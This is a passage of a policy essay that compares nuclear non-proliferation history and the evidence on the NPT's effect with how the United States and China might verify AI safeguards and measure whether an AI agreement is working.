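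The United States and China might reassure each other with a method like the American and Russian camera. On the day of the test, a Chinese official could choose the questions, and an American inspector could put them to an American model and report only the proportion it refused. The Chinese official would not see the model's weights. But the company could still give customers a different version from the one tested, so the test would be more convincing if it used the ordinary public service.

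An AI company may gain customers by refusing fewer requests, because safeguards also irritate legitimate users, such as a biologist whose harmless question mentions a dangerous virus. If one developer is noticeably more permissive, its rivals will feel pressure to relax their own rules. Russian nuclear plant managers sometimes neglected security to save money, but they faced no such competitive pressure, since a plant gains nothing when somebody steals its uranium.

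### The weakest developer

Suppose ten developers have models that could help make a biological weapon, and a terrorist group tries each model in turn. The group needs help from only one. The table uses invented figures and assumes that one developer's failure does not make another's more likely.

| Share of such attempts that nine developers block | Share that the tenth blocks | Chance that the group gets help |
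|---|---|---|
| 95% each | 95% | 40% |
| 99% each | 99% | 10% |
| 99% each | 50% | 54% |
| 99.9% each | 50% | 50% |
| 99.9% each | 0% | 100% |

If nine developers each block 99 per cent of attempts and a tenth blocks only half, a group that tries each developer once has a 54 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Making the nine ten times less likely to fail reduces that chance to 50 per cent, while bringing the tenth up to 99 per cent reduces it to 10. The two governments would therefore gain more from a minimum standard that every developer met than from excellent safeguards at the leading companies.

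Chan's plan to share information about malicious users would also help. If all ten developers block 95 per cent of attempts, and the companies' warnings lead to an arrest after the second attempt, the group's chance of success falls from 40 to about 10 per cent. This works only while no developer has a reputation for answering anything, because the group will go to such a developer first.

A developer can also obey the law and still have the weakest safeguards. A rule that requires "appropriate effective" safeguards is so vague that each government would decide what was good enough, and each would be tempted to be lenient with its own companies. A common test with a pass mark would leave less room for such leniency. The pass mark would have to rise over time. The rule would also have to cover more companies, because a smaller developer whose model is too weak to help make a virus this year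 may have a capable one next year.

The last row of the table describes an open-weight model whose users have removed its safeguards. A standard for refusals can't help after that, so the governments would have to prevent such a model's release or make sure it never learned the dangerous skill, for example by leaving certain virus research out of its training data. The July Brookings commentary warns that Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its companies, and notes that American policy also encourages open models. It suggests that the two countries work together on safeguards that remain in place after users download a model, which nobody yet knows how to build.

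## Judging whether the cooperation slowed the spread

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. People who think the cooperation worked often start with that difference, which is strong evidence only if Kennedy's forecast was a good estimate of how many countries would have had nuclear weapons without a treaty.

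### Kennedy's forecast

Kennedy drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, reports that McNamara thought eight more countries might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Many others might follow as the cost fell.

Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India and South Africa built one later, and the other four never did. He missed Pakistan and North Korea, but getting half the list right was not bad. His forecast that many more countries would follow was much less accurate.

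Kennedy also said he feared these numbers "unless we are successful", and he was arguing for a test ban at the time. His warning was meant to win support for that policy, so it was not a neutral estimate. If the policy worked, lower numbers would not show that the warning was wrong.

Forecasters at the time tended to assume that any country able to build a bomb would build one. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no such country had yet resisted the temptation, but Canada had, despite having its own reactors and having worked on the wartime bomb programme. A year after India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might go nuclear, but only three countries have built bombs since the test. Potter (2010) complains in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* that more recent predictions of a cascade of new nuclear states also take little account of research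 into why countries gave up the bomb.

Still, many governments were interested in the bomb. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences (2023), more than thirty states started weapons programmes and ten acquired the bomb (today's nine and South Africa). Even if some of these programmes were little more than studies, about twenty governments explored the option and then stopped. The treaty was not the reason all of them stopped. In 1958, for example, Charles de Gaulle ended France's joint project with Italy and West Germany.

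### Who signs the treaty

NPT members have sought nuclear weapons much less often than countries outside the treaty. But a country that doesn't want the bomb gives up nothing by signing, so the treaty would have attracted such countries even if it had restrained nobody.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have little interest in the bomb, and 1 per cent of them seek it in a given year. The other 20 are keen, and 30 per cent of them seek it. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect on any country's behaviour.

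| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with little interest | 76 | 4 |
| Keen countries | 8 | 12 |
| Expected number seeking the bomb | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Share seeking the bomb | 4% | 23% |

Non-members are six times as likely to seek the bomb, although the treaty did nothing.

Real countries seem to sort themselves this way. Verdier found that states with a long-running rival were slower to ratify. An earlier study by Way and Sasikumar, cited in a Stanton Foundation research memo, found that threatened states were unlikely to sign at all. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states that could join regional nuclear-free zones and found that armed disputes and nuclear resources both made ratification less likely.

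*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that nobody can infer a country's motives from its signing the treaty. One government may sign because it never wanted the bomb, and another because its allies forced it to. A third may sign sincerely, then be replaced by a government that regrets signing but can't expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. All three countries look the same in the data, and all have reason to claim that they never wanted the bomb.

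### What the statistics show

By 2016 researchers had published 13 statistical studies of the treaty's effect. Six found that members were less likely to seek or get nuclear weapons, and the other seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu then tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016).

They compared country-years, each of which is one country in one year. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances, then used that estimate and other characteristics to match country-years inside the treaty with similar ones outside. In the invented example, this would mean comparing keen members only with keen non-members, and the false effect would disappear.

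In their matched sample, the treaty still had a large effect. They estimated that a country had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14 per cent chance inside it. Among 100 similar countries, six or seven would be pursuing them in a given year without the treaty and about one with it.

The method works only if the measured characteristics capture how much a government wants the bomb, and governments hide that. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their result. CSIS accepts their result as the best statistical evidence available but doubts that statistics can ever settle the matter, because no government joined at random. There are also few cases, and researchers disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, so changing a few dates can change a result. And since nearly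 every country eventually joined, a few unusual holdouts, such as India and Israel, make up much of the comparison group in later years.

The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow combined statistics with declassified documents in his book *Signing Away the Bomb*. He thinks the treaty has worked surprisingly well for an agreement with no means of enforcement of its own. In the chapter *Compliance* (Kaplow 2022), he argues that each member keeps its promise only while it expects the others to, and judges this by how many have recently cheated. In data on members' weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010, he found that members were more likely to seek the bomb when there had been more violations in recent years.

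That fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but some of the pattern may come from regional rivalries, since Iran had good reason to fear an Iraqi bomb whether or not it cared about the treaty's record. Kaplow's main example is Japan, which repeatedly considered whether to build a bomb, but we can't tell from one country how common the reasoning was.

Kaplow also found that the treaty can do harm. The book's last chapter, *Conclusion* (2022), links membership to latent capability, meaning the skills and plants that would let a country build a bomb later. He and Robert Brown had earlier found that countries receiving IAEA help with making or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek weapons. That finding may overstate the harm, because a government that already wants a bomb has more reason to ask for that kind of help.

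Kaplow's more recent work, which he summarises in *Research*, gives a reason not to apply Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures to the present. In a 2024 study, he built statistical models of proliferation, each using data from a single period, and tested how well they predicted proliferation in the other periods. He concluded that the causes of proliferation had changed since 1945. An effect averaged over several decades may therefore be too high or too low for today.

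### Other reasons to go without

Many scholars give most of the credit to American protection. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Australia could all have built bombs but didn't, and all were American allies. Among the countries that did build them, India, Israel and South Africa had no treaty promising a nuclear power's protection, and Pakistan's alliance with the United States had not saved it from defeat by India in 1971. Protection explains much of the pattern, but not Britain and France, which were in NATO and built bombs anyway. In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, the historian Hal Brands also wonders how much of the restraint came from the promise of protection and how much from the American troops that backed it.

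The treaty may have been part of this bargain rather than an alternative to it. In Japan, a hawkish faction of the ruling party delayed ratification because it wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Before the parliamentary debate, the Ford administration reaffirmed that it would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack, and Japan ratified in 1976.

The case for threats is harder to test, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and a country it deterred looks just like one that never wanted nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argues in a book on American non-proliferation policy that leaders who depend on the United States expect sanctions and so never start a programme. If he is right, the sanctions actually imposed fell mostly on the governments least likely to give in, which makes sanctions look weaker than they are. Fuhrmann, reviewing the book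 for H-Diplo/ISSF, reads it as implying that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers without the threat of sanctions.

Threats and the treaty also reinforced each other. In 1976, IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in Taiwan's plutonium accounts, which gave Washington firmer grounds for its threat to cut off aid.

A third group of scholars looks for causes inside countries. Etel Solingen argues that leaders who stake their careers on foreign trade and investment avoid building nuclear weapons because doing so would drive both away. Others think the weapons are difficult to build. Jacques Hymans, for example, blames many failures on rulers who bullied their scientists and promoted loyal but incompetent people. Libya, which bought centrifuges but could not get them to work together as a plant, fits this explanation well. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most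 of the countries with the best engineers chose not to build nuclear weapons.

### Sweden, Argentina and Brazil

Sweden had uranium, reactors and good physicists, and its military commander publicly asked for nuclear weapons in the 1950s. It was neutral, so it had no formal American guarantee of protection, although some Swedish planners expected American help in a war. The governing Social Democrats split over the bomb, and from the late 1950s Prime Minister Tage Erlander kept putting off a decision. By the mid-1960s the armed forces had lost interest too, because a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional weapons.

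Sweden changed its mind before it signed the treaty in August 1968, so the NPT did not cause the change. Domestic politics and cost explain it better, though American policy also helped. The United States supplied cheap enriched fuel under inspection, which made Sweden's own heavy-water reactors look like a waste of money. Those reactors were better suited to making plutonium for bombs. By signing the treaty, Sweden promised not to build the weapons it had until then only postponed.

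The order of events in Argentina and Brazil counts against the view that American export controls or joining the NPT kept them from building nuclear weapons. Both countries rejected the treaty and built enrichment plants under military rule. The United States tightened controls on its nuclear exports in 1978, but both programmes kept growing, so the controls were not enough. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. In 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a shaft that Brazil's air force had dug, apparently for nuclear tests, and the next year the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after the danger had passed.

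The return of civilian government looks like the main cause, but the generals had started nuclear cooperation between Brazil and Argentina in 1980. Export rules probably mattered too. In 1990 Germany, Brazil's main nuclear supplier, announced that it would require buyers to open all their nuclear plants to inspection. It is hard to say whether Collor would have gone as far without that requirement.

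### What Moscow added

Bell et al. (2023) treat collaboration with the Soviet Union as one of several tools of American policy, and attribute that policy's success to American military, economic and nuclear-industrial power. Most of the evidence above supports them. Most of the countries that came closest to a bomb and stopped were American allies or traded with the West. One has to look for the Soviet contribution in countries that Washington had little influence over, or that might have played one superpower off against the other.

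The Soviet Union helped stop nuclear weapons from spreading to Eastern Europe, but it would probably have done so without any agreement with Washington, because it did not want its allies to have bombs. Czechoslovakia and East Germany had the industry for a weapons programme, and the United States could have done almost nothing to stop them. The Soviet Union supplied their reactors and took back the used fuel, which contained plutonium. Romania, the most independent of the allies, bought reactors from the West and secretly separated a little plutonium in the 1980s.

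Moscow also offered South Korea and Taiwan no help when Washington pressured them in the 1970s. This took little restraint, since both were firmly anti-communist and unlikely to ask. Libya is a better test of Soviet restraint, because it had oil money, was hostile to Washington and could look for other suppliers. The Soviet Union reportedly made it ratify the NPT in 1975 before supplying a research reactor. If Moscow had competed for such customers, as it did in the 1950s, American refusals would have had much less effect.

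Common export rules had a similar effect on countries that were not seeking a bomb. Indonesia showed little interest in the NPT until it wanted nuclear power. In August 1978 its research minister, B. J. Habibie, told parliament that Indonesia should ratify the treaty because this would allow talks on foreign nuclear assistance. This is good evidence that the exporters' rules brought countries into the treaty, but weaker evidence that they prevented a bomb. France and West Germany also sold more of the sensitive equipment than the Soviet Union did, so their agreement to the rules mattered more than Soviet agreement.

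North Korea's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest case of cooperation achieving something that American pressure could not have. Washington had no embassy in Pyongyang and no aid to cut off. At American urging, Moscow persuaded its ally to join in December 1985 by offering it power reactors. The IAEA then sent North Korea the wrong kind of safeguards agreement, which helped it delay inspections. The Soviet Union collapsed before it had built the reactors, and Moscow lost its leverage.

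Joining the treaty still exposed and delayed North Korea's programme, but did not end it. When inspectors finally arrived in 1992, their samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The dispute led to a deal with the United States in 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, nearly 21 years after joining. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* states that no country has built a bomb while under the treaty and its safeguards, but American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have made one or two before it left.

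The Soviet Union contributed most by helping to draft the treaty. A purely American treaty would have looked like a NATO document, and many non-aligned countries would have stayed out. If Fuhrmann and Lupu are even roughly right about the treaty's effect, the joint drafting mattered more than anything the two powers later did about a particular country. Nobody can say how many countries the cooperation kept from building bombs. A few seems more plausible than the dozen or so implied by Kennedy's forecast, because many of the most likely candidates had other reasons to stop.

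### Whether two powers were easier than three

Some scholars argue that the regime depended on how power was distributed at the time. Two superpowers could agree on a text and persuade their allies to accept it, and after 1991 the United States could do much of the work alone. With more great powers, a country that dislikes one supplier's conditions can try another. For instance, Russia is building reactors in Egypt, although Egypt has refused the IAEA's stricter inspections. After North Korea left the treaty, the United States tried to make withdrawal harder, but Russia and China did not support the idea and the effort failed.

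According to the Quincy Institute's brief, Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and both Russia and China backed sanctions against North Korea. Now Russia relies on Iranian and North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, and China buys more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020. Russia and China need countries whose nuclear programs they once tried to restrain, much as the United States needed Pakistan in the 1980s. The United States also helped weaken cooperation by abandoning the Iran deal in 2018. It later turned down a Russian offer to keep to New START's limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, and President Trump wants wider talks that include China.

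Still, having only two great powers was not enough by itself, since the same two competed to give nuclear technology away in the 1950s. The treaty also hasn't fallen apart since the two-power era ended. Horovitz and Schneider (2026), in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, reject the view that three failed review conferences in a row are a catastrophe. Keeping a treaty is much easier than writing one, since members need only go on doing what they already do. Negotiating the NPT from nothing would surely be harder today, because Washington, Moscow, Beijing and Delhi would all need to agree.

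AI today has two leading powers, as nuclear weapons did in 1968. But a single outside developer can publish an AI model for anyone to use, while France and China could not give the bomb to everyone in the 1960s.

### How to tell whether an AI agreement was working

If the United States and China agreed to keep models with a certain hacking ability off the internet, the natural measure of success would be the time between the ability's first appearance and its general availability. In July 2026, AISI put that gap at four to seven months for cyber abilities.

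The starting date is hard to establish because developers test models privately. If a model has an ability in January, its developer announces the ability in April, and an open model matches it in August, the measured gap is four months but the real gap is seven. If a company became more secretive and delayed its announcements, the measured gap would shrink and the agreement would look less effective.

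The gap could also grow for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as a shortage of chips in China. To account for this, researchers could compare the restricted ability with an unrestricted one. If the gap for hacking grew from five months to eleven, while the gap for ordinary programming grew from five to eight, the agreement would seem to account for three of the six extra months. But a developer that withholds a model's weights also withholds its programming ability, so the agreement would have caused some of the delay in programming too. Its true effect would probably be between three and six months.

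Counting the developers or countries with the ability would have the same problem as counting nuclear states. Ten companies might stop just below the agreed threshold but be able to cross it within weeks, much as some NPT members have stopped just short of a bomb. A long list of signatories would also be misleading, because governments with no AI industry would sign first. If regulators refused no licences, companies could have stopped applying, or the regulators could be approving everything.

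The agreement is meant to prevent attacks, but the most serious ones are rare. If terrorists used AI in a biological attack 0.6 times a year on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in five years. Five years without one would therefore be consistent with a fairly high risk. Smaller cyberattacks are common enough to count, but the count would rise if victims reported more of them and fall if banks improved their defences.

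A more direct test would be to give testers with no special access a fixed budget every few months and see whether they could obtain the restricted ability from an open model, a stolen copy or a careless company. A rise in the price of obtaining it would be a good sign, but could mislead if the testers were less skilled than real criminals or less willing to deal with them. The two governments would also have to agree on who saw the results.

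Forecasts made before the agreement began would help. Forecasters could write down when they expected an open model to have the ability, both with the agreement and without it. Nobody could check the second date, but at least no one would have adjusted it afterwards. Officials arguing for the agreement should not be the ones to estimate it.

Extra months help only if defenders use them, so researchers could also measure how many vulnerable systems their owners had fixed by the day the hacking ability became public. Software companies can easily count the fixes they have issued. It is harder to find out whether a hospital has installed them, and the hospitals that answer a survey are probably the ones that did.
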